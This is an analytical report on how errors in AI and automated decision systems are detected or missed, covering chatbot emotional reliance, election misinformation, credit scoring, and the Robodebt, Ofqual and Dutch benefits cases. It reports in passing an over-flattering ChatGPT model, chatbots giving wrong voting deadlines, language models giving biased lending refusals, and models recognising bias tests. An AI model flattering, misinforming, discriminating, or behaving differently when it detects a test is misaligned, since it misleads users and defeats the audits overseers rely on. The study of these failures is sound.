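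This would have been harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. The researchers chose to follow therapy because they knew it had become important. An alarm about users' gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and perhaps nobody would have thought it worth investigating. When the method used topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it raised no alarm about therapy.

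OpenAI also knew of the risk by October 2024. It had discussed emotional reliance in a safety document that August, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a year later that the company had been tracking such use for "the past year or so". An alarm in October 2024 would therefore have been news mainly to people outside the company.

Many of the users were satisfied. About 20% of the posts that mentioned therapy but not attachment told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. If some users were becoming dependent on the chatbot, a company that relied on complaints would have missed it because those users were satisfied. However, growing emotional use is not itself a failure, and forum posts cannot show how many people it harmed.

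In April 2025, users' complaints made OpenAI withdraw an excessively agreeable model. But users also complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 that August. In the week after the release, they wrote 1,332 posts on the forum objecting to the change, and at least 406 of these (30%) involved emotional support or attachment to the old model.

### Wrong answers about voting

Independent testers can find faults that customers miss. On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, in which researchers asked each product common questions from Google's search suggestions and checked the answers.

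The nonprofit's founder reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic told McQue that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

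Many customers could have run into such errors. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. But people who ask about a deadline don't know it, so they are unlikely to spot a wrong answer. If the chatbot gives a date that is too late, they find out after registration has closed, and they may not need the information again for two years. If the date is too early, they register in time and never notice. Each deadline also applies to only one state, so other users cannot easily confirm the mistake as they could with ChatGPT's flattery.

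Customers also see only their own answers, so they miss faults that show up only when different people's answers are compared. The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker would notice a refusal but could not tell that English speakers got answers more often.

Other testers had found similar problems earlier. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In October, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described how The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. One of ChatGPT's guides included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

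Because election rules are public, testers can check thousands of chatbot answers against them without waiting for anyone to miss a vote. Publishing the error rates lets people compare chatbots before relying on one, which makes what Nelson calls an experience good more like a search good. This puts some market pressure on the companies, and Microsoft told McQue that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Advice about a quarrel is much harder to test this way because there is no official answer to compare it with.

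### When the buyer is not the person harmed

ChatGPT's users could at least stop using it. Tenants, patients and job applicants often have no such choice, because a landlord, hospital or employer buys the system that assesses them. For example, the Black patients whose needs the health-risk score underestimated were not the developer's customers, and most of them probably never knew the score existed.

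Companies still have reasons to care about people who don't pay them, though each helps only with some failures. A scandal damages a company's reputation, insurers charge more for risky products, and business customers have the expertise to demand better ones.

A failure damages a company's reputation only after someone has discovered it and made it public. The risk of that damage gives the company a reason to look for problems before others find them, and this reason is probably stronger for a well-known product like ChatGPT than for a scoring tool little known outside its industry.

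Insurers can require tests before they cover an AI system. They also see claims from many clients, so they may spot a pattern that each client would take for bad luck. But people who don't know that an AI system harmed them don't file claims, and an insurer worried about AI can exclude it from the policy without investigating.

Business customers are the most promising of the three. They handle thousands of cases, they can afford to run tests, and suppliers cannot easily ignore the large ones. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects staff comments on an AI scribe and corrections to its notes, then passes recurring errors on to the developer. The staff have good reason to take part because errors in the notes make more work for them.

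Business customers can be expected to pursue errors that cost them money, as a bank does when its model approves borrowers who fail to repay. They have a much worse record with errors that harm other people. Outside researchers, not the hospitals using it, exposed the bias in the health-risk score, and the British Post Office, as Horizon's customer, prosecuted sub-postmasters over the software's errors.

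## Does a lender find out which loan decisions were wrong?

A lender finds out about its bad approvals when missed payments appear in its accounts, within months or years. Its accounts don't show which refusals were wrong, although each one loses the lender a profit and leaves the applicant without a loan.

The records of LendingClub, a US company that arranged personal loans online, include repayment outcomes only for the loans it made. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans from 2012 with a known outcome, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. LendingClub turned down 337,277 applications that year, including 180,903 with credit scores below 660. No one with a score that low got a loan, so the records contain no borrowers comparable to those applicants.

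The unseen losses can be nearly as large as the visible ones. To estimate profits, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) assumes an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. The lender earns $65 if the borrower repays. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers half of what it is owed, it loses $155. It should therefore approve anyone whose risk of default is below about 30%. If it approves 100 people with a 35% risk, it loses about $1,200 and sees 35 defaults. Refusing 100 people with a 25% risk forgoes about $1,000 in profit, but the lender never sees whether those people would have repaid.

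### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. It is the credit industry's answer to the selective-labels problem. Common methods include:

- treating every refused applicant as a defaulter
- scoring the refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones, and counting those with the worst scores as defaulters
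- giving extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused applicants
- modelling the approval decision and the repayment together, to allow for things the lender knew but didn't record

The second and third methods assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same file, and the similar estimates for bail make an equivalent assumption. For loans, this is plausible if one automated score made every decision, but not if staff also considered something missing from the file, such as a court judgment for debt. The fourth method allows for such information but usually has to assume how the information's effects are distributed.

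Kozodoi and colleagues could test these methods because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the normal way. Monedo usually accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If those figures are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have gone bad, and the rest would have repaid. Refusing the people who would have repaid may still have been sensible, since Monedo could not tell them apart from the others.

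Reject inference improved the lending decisions slightly at best. The researchers used each model to pick the safest-looking 20 to 40% of applicants. With a model trained only on accepted borrowers, 23.9% of the loans went bad. Treating all refused applicants as defaulters raised this to 31.4%, and the best version of the fourth method left it almost unchanged at 23.8%. The researchers' own method, which guesses outcomes for only some of the refused applicants, lowered it to 22.1%. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed the earlier studies of one simple method, augmentation, and found no significant improvement in any of them.

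The researchers had more success estimating how good a model was. When they tested models only on accepted borrowers, their estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.12, which is a large error given that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The error fell to 0.01 when they also included refused applicants, repeatedly drawing a random outcome for each one according to that person's estimated risk. A lender could use this method to learn that its model is worse than it looks, but not to learn which refusals were mistakes.

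A lender's own records may not show which loan decisions were wrong. To correct for unrecorded reasons behind refusals, analysts look for a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the approval decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study, co-written by Bücker, of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. The 2013 study relied on how long applicants had lived at their address, which seemed to have no effect on approval but turned out to have almost no connection with repayment either. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics met both conditions, nor did any of the six that Bücker checked in LendingClub's records for 2014.

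Bücker proves that this is to be expected if a lender makes the best use of its information, because the lender will already be using any characteristic that improves its predictions. As a result, the estimate for the German bank was very imprecise. By a rough 95% range, a good risk's odds of approval were between 1.6 and 630,000 times those of a bad risk with the same file, so the bank could have been anything from barely selective to almost free of mistakes.

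A lender can't confirm that its past refusals were right by checking whether a model agrees with them. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a scorecard built from approved small-business applicants in Malaysia to 264 refused ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them as high risk, and the paper concluded that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the agreement shows only that the 256 resembled accepted borrowers who had defaulted.

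Other lenders' records are more informative. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to track how refused applicants repaid other loans. Over 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan on their report, and the refused applicants defaulted more often than the accepted ones. This supports the lenders' judgement on average, but it is weaker evidence about individuals, since someone who keeps up with a credit card might still struggle with a mortgage. The method also leaves out people who couldn't borrow anywhere, for whom a wrongful refusal probably matters most.

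### What a refused applicant learns

The applicant at least knows about the refusal, and US law entitles them to reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender to send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

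The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, explains what counts as a reason in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must name the main factors it actually used, and the agency considers listing more than four unlikely to be helpful. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

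A notice can help an applicant find a factual error. For example, someone refused for unpaid debts they don't have can check their credit report and dispute the entry. But the notice doesn't show how the lender treats other people. Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people with equally strong finances, and refuses 150 of the Black applicants and 100 of the White ones. All 250 notices cite the applicant's debts, and every applicant has debts. About 50 of the refused Black applicants would have got a loan if the lender had treated both groups alike, but none of the 150 can tell from the notice whether they are one of them.

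Complex models make even the stated reasons harder to trust. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned lenders not to use an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

### What mortgage data add

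Finding out whether a lender treats groups differently requires comparing many applications. The public can do this for mortgages because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many US lenders to report each application and its result. They reported about 10 million applications for 2023, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). For the most common type of home-purchase loan, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants.

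The public data include the applicant's income, the size of the loan, the debt-to-income ratio and the reasons for a refusal. They omit credit scores, savings, employment history and details of debts, any of which might explain part of the gap. They also don't record who repaid, so they cannot show whether an approval or refusal was a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential HMDA data from 2018 to 2021 in which the gaps persisted after accounting for credit scores. Lenders were also more likely to give applicants of colour the reason "Other", which leaves an applicant with nothing to correct or dispute.

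Outsiders have no comparable data on credit cards or personal loans, and the law generally forbids lenders from asking those applicants about their race. The CFPB requires lenders to comply with its reporting rule for small-business loans by 1 January 2028.

### Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation within days. After examining data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, it reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories, which may justify different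 limits. The regulator also criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

The couples had noticed a real difference but could not tell what had caused it. Outsiders examining Upstart, an online lender whose model considered applicants' education, began with a more careful comparison. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. *Educational Redlining* (2020) reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

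Later that year Upstart agreed to let a civil-rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model. By the end of 2021 the firm had found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones. The firm later proposed an alternative model that would narrow the gap, but Upstart doubted that the alternative was accurate enough. The firm's final report in March 2024 left the disagreement unresolved. Such disputes are hard to settle because an alternative model would approve some people whom the existing one refuses, and nobody has seen how they would repay.

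In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, without admitting wrongdoing. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had been refinancing student loans for about a decade by then, so the practice may have gone unnoticed for years. A refused applicant would have had little chance of discovering it, but the attorney general could demand the company's internal records.

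### Experiments with language models

If a language model makes the decision, researchers can change one fact about an applicant and ask it again. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They submitted each application twice, the second time replacing the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a mostly White neighbourhood that had a similar relative income and was in the same metropolitan area.

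Three of the four small open models tested refused the original applications more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so a regulator who compared only its refusal rates would have missed that it gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from these neighbourhoods, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered ones.

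In several states, a finance-trained model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the researchers had given it no credit histories. If a lender copied that reason into an adverse action notice, the applicant might try to fix a problem that didn't exist. Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

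*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer and mostly much larger models, which did better. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and signalled race and gender only through the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. But the lending test used only 12 invented credit files, and its rankings were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid. When asked what the request was for, the models also identified undisguised tests as checks for bias 89% of the time.

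The two results are compatible. A name is a weaker signal than a stated minority share, and Agarwal and colleagues' models had no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. Neither experiment examined a system that a lender uses.

Equal decisions may also hide a bias that could appear later. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary paper by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), tested a model on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model treated both alike, but its internal activity still distinguished them. When the researchers artificially amplified that difference, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. This doesn't show that the model would discriminate in ordinary use. However, the paper also found that changing the prompt or retraining the model could introduce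 bias, so a lender should repeat its checks after doing either.

### The incentive to look

Whether a lender runs such comparisons on its own system depends partly on whether it would be liable for what it found. Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral rule with unequal effects, such as Earnest's alleged use of college default rates. A lender could defend such a rule by showing a legitimate business need for it. Regulation B recognised disparate impact for nearly 50 years, but in April 2026 the CFPB removed it from the rule, effective 21 July. The agency concluded that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to a decision's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

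Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept that reading. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued on 29 October. This was the second lawsuit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

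Other laws still give some lenders a reason to check. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025, but in September 2026 mortgage lenders asked a court to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The lenders argue that the rules push them to take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

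The federal change could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). Some lenders may have avoided tests for fear that a plaintiff would use the results against them, and they now have less to fear. But lenders also have less reason to pay for tests if they would not have to fix the problems they found, and this effect is probably stronger. Federal examiners may also be checking less, since Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as following other moves to curb fair-lending supervision. The loss of feedback is likely to be greatest for credit cards and personal loans, where outsiders have no public data to check.

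## Do voters and legislatures catch errors in government systems?

A borrower can try another lender, but people on benefits usually have only one agency, so they must rely on politics or the courts if its software makes mistakes.

A vote carries little information about any one fault. Each voter judges a government's record on taxes, hospitals and everything else with a single choice, and national elections usually come three to five years apart. A government can also lose the votes of everyone its system harmed and still win comfortably if those people are few, or if other voters suspect the people harmed of cheating.

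In retrospective voting, people judge a government by its record. Moffett organises the research on its limits around four steps that Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra proposed in 2013: voters observe what happened, evaluate it, attribute it to somebody and vote accordingly. These steps resemble the chain from an AI failure to its correction, and voters have trouble with several of them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Bryan Caplan and three co-authors found that people routinely make major mistakes about which branch or level of government is responsible for a policy's results.

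Voters also seem to be short-sighted. According to Achen, studies usually find that they respond mainly to recent events, although he found them less short-sighted in the Montana wheat counties of the 1930s, where the economy was extremely volatile. A government may therefore lose few votes over a system that goes wrong early in its term.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures can look for errors between elections. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agencies' work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and investigates when they do.

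McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, and that this is a sensible choice rather than neglect. Laws are often vague, so an inspector may not recognise a violation until somebody objects to it. But Congress also carries out a lot of oversight that no complaint prompted, and Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on how agencies behave.

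Fire-alarm oversight relies on complaints, so it misses errors that people cannot see, such as when a claimant is not offered a benefit because a model ranked them too low.

### England's exam grades, 2020

The UK government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. In England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the estimates, giving considerable weight to the school's past results. If nobody at a school had earned an A in chemistry for years, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get one. Ofqual adjusted the estimates because most schools' estimates were generous. Without the adjustment, A-level results would have risen by 12%, according to a timeline in Tes' *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn* (2020).

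AOL's *Timeline* (2020) recounts that in July the House of Commons education committee warned that the system risked being unfair to disadvantaged pupils and that not everyone would be able to use the appeals process. The government went ahead, and pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that about 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested and threatened legal action, and on 17 August Ofqual announced that it would use the teachers' grades instead.

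Several things made this unusually fast:

- Every pupil got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'.
- The teachers' estimates showed pupils what grade they might otherwise have received.
- University places depended on the grades, so a correction a few months later would have been of little use.
- The families were numerous and vocal, and few people thought the pupils had done anything wrong.
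- The government already had the teachers' grades and could switch to them overnight.

Scotland had also set a precedent by reversing 124,000 of its own adjusted results a week after publishing them on 4 August. The next UK general election was not due until 2024, so ministers were responding to public anger rather than an imminent vote.

The public outcry was better evidence that people rejected the system than that its grades were inaccurate. In a *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor said that the model had failed to win public confidence even where it worked as intended. Ofqual had known about some real faults. About 0.2% of grades, those of bright pupils at schools with poor past results, were doubtful. The model also did not adjust grades in very small classes, which particularly helped private schools.

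Ofqual had relied on appeals to correct the odd results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, which reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations, found that people had checked few individual grades before results day. It also found that many people believed the models had disadvantaged poorer pupils, although the regulators' analyses showed no widening of the gap between groups. The government's remedy removed the odd results but also brought back the generous estimates that the model was meant to correct.

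### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The Department of Human Services took a person's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over a period, often the whole year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assume the person had earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 on benefits. The department demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier.

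The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging their earnings could not prove a debt. The timeline below draws mainly on an overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), written by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme.

| Date | Signal | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers warn that averaging may conflict with the law | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
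| December 2016 | Press reports and a letter to the minister from the main welfare charities' council describe wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules against a debt that rests on averaging | The department neither appeals nor changes the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds technical problems but accepts the method | Ministers cite the report as proof that the scheme is lawful |
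| 2017 | A Senate committee makes adverse findings | Ministers cite the Ombudsman's report in reply |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors write in draft advice that averaging is not permissible | Officials never have the advice finalised |
| May 2019 | The government wins a general election | The scheme continues |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government prepares to settle a court case |
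| November 2019 | The Federal Court declares that averaging alone is not enough | The government stops relying on it |

The failure came to light quickly. The department moved from about 1,000 trial cases to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and the minister knew of the complaints three months later. By late January 2017, the department's own figures showed that it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed. The government then took almost three more years to correct the fault.

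The tribunal could have stopped the scheme early. Carney issued the first of five rulings on 8 March 2017, according to Shorten, the minister who later discussed the royal commission's findings. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other claimants could not learn from them. The department corrected the debts of people who won and kept averaging everyone else's earnings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

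The Ombudsman's investigation came closer to a police patrol, but he depended on the agencies for his evidence. Officials first gave him only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled him, but the Commission lacked enough admissible evidence to refer her for prosecution.

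Voters learned little of this before the 2019 election because the government had not disclosed the solicitors' draft advice or a March 2019 warning from its own litigation lawyers. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, had authorised work on the proposal as social services minister in 2015, and his government won re-election while the scheme was still running. The win doesn't show that voters approved of Robodebt, because it was one of many issues in the election. The government later refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 2% of the electorate, so it could have lost many of their votes and still won.

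The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also blamed politicians for encouraging distrust of people on benefits. She found that there was very little welfare fraud, and called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes". Ministers who had promised to recover money from cheats had little to gain by admitting that many of the people they pursued owed nothing.

Two claimants finally changed the government's position by going to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling, but it also asked for the Solicitor-General's advice. That advice led the government to settle the second case and accept the court's declaration. The government later agreed to repay A$746 million and write off A$1.751 billion in debts.

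### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to look for incorrect applications for childcare benefits. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). It helped determine whom officials investigated, but harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. The government ruined thousands of families for minor mistakes or for unknowingly using a fraudulent childcare company. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict approach for years and softened it only in 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021).

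Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, exposed the scandal, although the government repeatedly gave parliament false or incomplete answers. A parliamentary committee published a damning report on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said voters would decide what the next cabinet looked like (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

Two months later, voters returned the same four-party coalition with 78 of the 150 seats, up from 76, and Rutte's party gained one seat (Otjes and Voerman, 2022, *The Netherlands*). Omtzigt's party, also in the coalition, lost four seats, and Leijten's opposition party lost five.

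In *Parliamentary Election in the Netherlands, 17 March 2021*, Otjes (2021) concludes that the scandal did not hurt the coalition in the election. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and most voters approved of how Rutte was handling it. The cabinet also resigned before parliament could debate the committee's report, which kept the scandal from becoming a major political dispute. The victims also had few votes. Each seat took about 69,500 votes, so the coalition would have lost about one seat if 60,000 parents had abandoned it in protest.

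Dutch voters may have acted reasonably even if their votes gave the tax authorities no information about the risk model. Governments often lose votes after events they did not cause, and many researchers take this as a sign that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that rational voters would react to such events too, because a shock changes what they can learn about their government. By that reasoning, the pandemic gave every Dutch voter a year of evidence about Rutte's leadership, while most had no experience of the childcare benefits system.

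### When political pressure works quickly

English pupils had advantages that the Australian and Dutch claimants lacked.

| | English exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm reach many people at once? | Yes, on one morning | Partly, at 20,000 letters a week | No, it built up over years |
| Could they tell that something was wrong? | Yes, from the teachers' estimates | Some could, if they had old payslips | They saw the demands, but probably not why officials had picked them |
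| Did other voters sympathise? | Yes | Ministers portrayed them as undeserving | Officials treated them as suspected fraudsters |
| Could the government reverse course cheaply? | Yes, it already had other grades | No, it would lose savings and owe refunds | No, it would owe compensation |
| How long did correction take? | 4 days from the results | Nearly 3 years from the first wave of complaints | More than 5 years from the model's introduction to the softer repayment rules |

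The first three rows affect how quickly the public learns of a fault and starts to care about it. The fourth affects whether the government acts, and it probably explains most of Robodebt's delay. These three famous scandals are a poor sample because they exclude systems whose faults nobody noticed, which would presumably do worse on every row.

These systems were also much simpler than modern AI. Robodebt averaged people's earnings, Ofqual's model adjusted grades statistically, and the Dutch tax authorities scored applications for risk. The lessons about who notices a fault and why a government resists correcting it should still apply to modern AI, because they don't depend on the software. But a journalist could explain Robodebt's error in a sentence, and one legal principle applied to every debt based on averaging. A language model might make a different mistake in each case, which would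 make it harder to show a common cause.

Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms are a more recent case. One of them, the "Model Abroad", relies partly on nationality to look for people who still receive benefits after leaving the country without saying so. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports that, according to Amnesty International, 90% of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to be fraud. That figure alone doesn't show that the model works badly. If only 2% of recipients had secretly moved abroad, an agency that picked people at random would be wrong 98% of the time.

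If the model is at fault, political pressure will probably be slow to correct it. The agency investigates people one at a time, and those it clears may never learn that an algorithm picked them. A model based on nationality is likely to affect foreign citizens most, and they cannot vote in Danish parliamentary elections. Claimants suspected of fraud also attract little sympathy. Pressure would probably come faster over Medicare's pilot of AI in approving treatments, because older Americans vote in large numbers.

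The Danish evidence fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it. An advocacy group publicised the problem and was still asking the authorities to allow audits in November 2024. But its report attracted political attention, and one report isn't enough to establish how long a correction would take.

### Opposition parties, the press and inquiries

Elections may have most of their effect indirectly. Opposition parties and journalists gain from exposing a government's mistakes, and ministers who want to keep their jobs have to respond long before polling day. England's exam grades and the Dutch cabinet's resignation both support this view. In England, ministers gave in years before they had to face the voters. In the Dutch case, the Venice Commission (2021), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found serious failings in all branches of the state but concluded that its checks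 had "eventually" worked.

Australia's 2022 election also produced information that the 2019 election had not. Labor had promised a royal commission into Robodebt while in opposition, as Prime Minister Albanese noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It set one up that August after winning power. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and showed how officials had concealed the scheme's legal problems. But the scheme had already been over for 33 months when the commission was set up, so the inquiry came too late to shorten this failure, though it could help prevent a similar one. Britain's parliament acted even more slowly on the Post Office's Horizon software, quashing the resulting convictions only in 2024.

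The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make future errors easier to find: the tribunal should publish important social security rulings, officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the government should consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Some reforms followed, including to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. But in March 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions.

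Indirect pressure also depends on outsiders being able to get the facts. By the end of 2017, journalists, charities, members of parliament and a Senate committee had criticised Robodebt, yet the scheme ran for almost two more years. The government could dismiss their criticism because it controlled the legal advice and could point to the Ombudsman's report. But when a claimant took it to the Federal Court, it had to either defend averaging before a judge or give up the debt.

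## What do appeals, lawsuits and mandatory reports bring to light?

Two claimants took Robodebt to court, but most people with a good claim never make one, so courts and appeal bodies hear about only a small part of what goes wrong.

### From injury to claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how legal disputes begin. People first have to notice that something has injured them (naming), then hold somebody responsible (blaming) and ask for a remedy (claiming). Many grievances never become claims, because people put the harm down to bad luck or decide that a claim isn't worth the trouble.

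Researchers can estimate how many patients injured by medical negligence never file a claim, because experts can judge from hospital files who was injured by a mistake, whether or not anyone complained. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) identified 280 patients whom negligence had injured in New York hospitals in 1984. Eight of them filed a claim, and the rate was about 1.5% after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) similarly found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

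Patients who sue often were not injured by negligence. In the Utah and Colorado sample, 18 patients filed claims, and the reviewers found no negligence in 14 of those cases. The reviewers worked from files and may have missed some negligence, but lawsuits were still a poor guide to where it occurred in these hospitals.

When a decision is made with AI, recognising a harm ("naming") can be easier than in medicine, because a refused loan or treatment usually comes with a letter. Attributing the harm to the AI ("blaming") is harder if the letter doesn't mention any software. Seeking a remedy ("claiming") costs less if people can appeal to the organisation that refused them instead of suing it.

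### How many denials were wrong?

US health insurance provides the largest set of figures on such appeals. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, and in 2024, 33 million of its members were in private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment.

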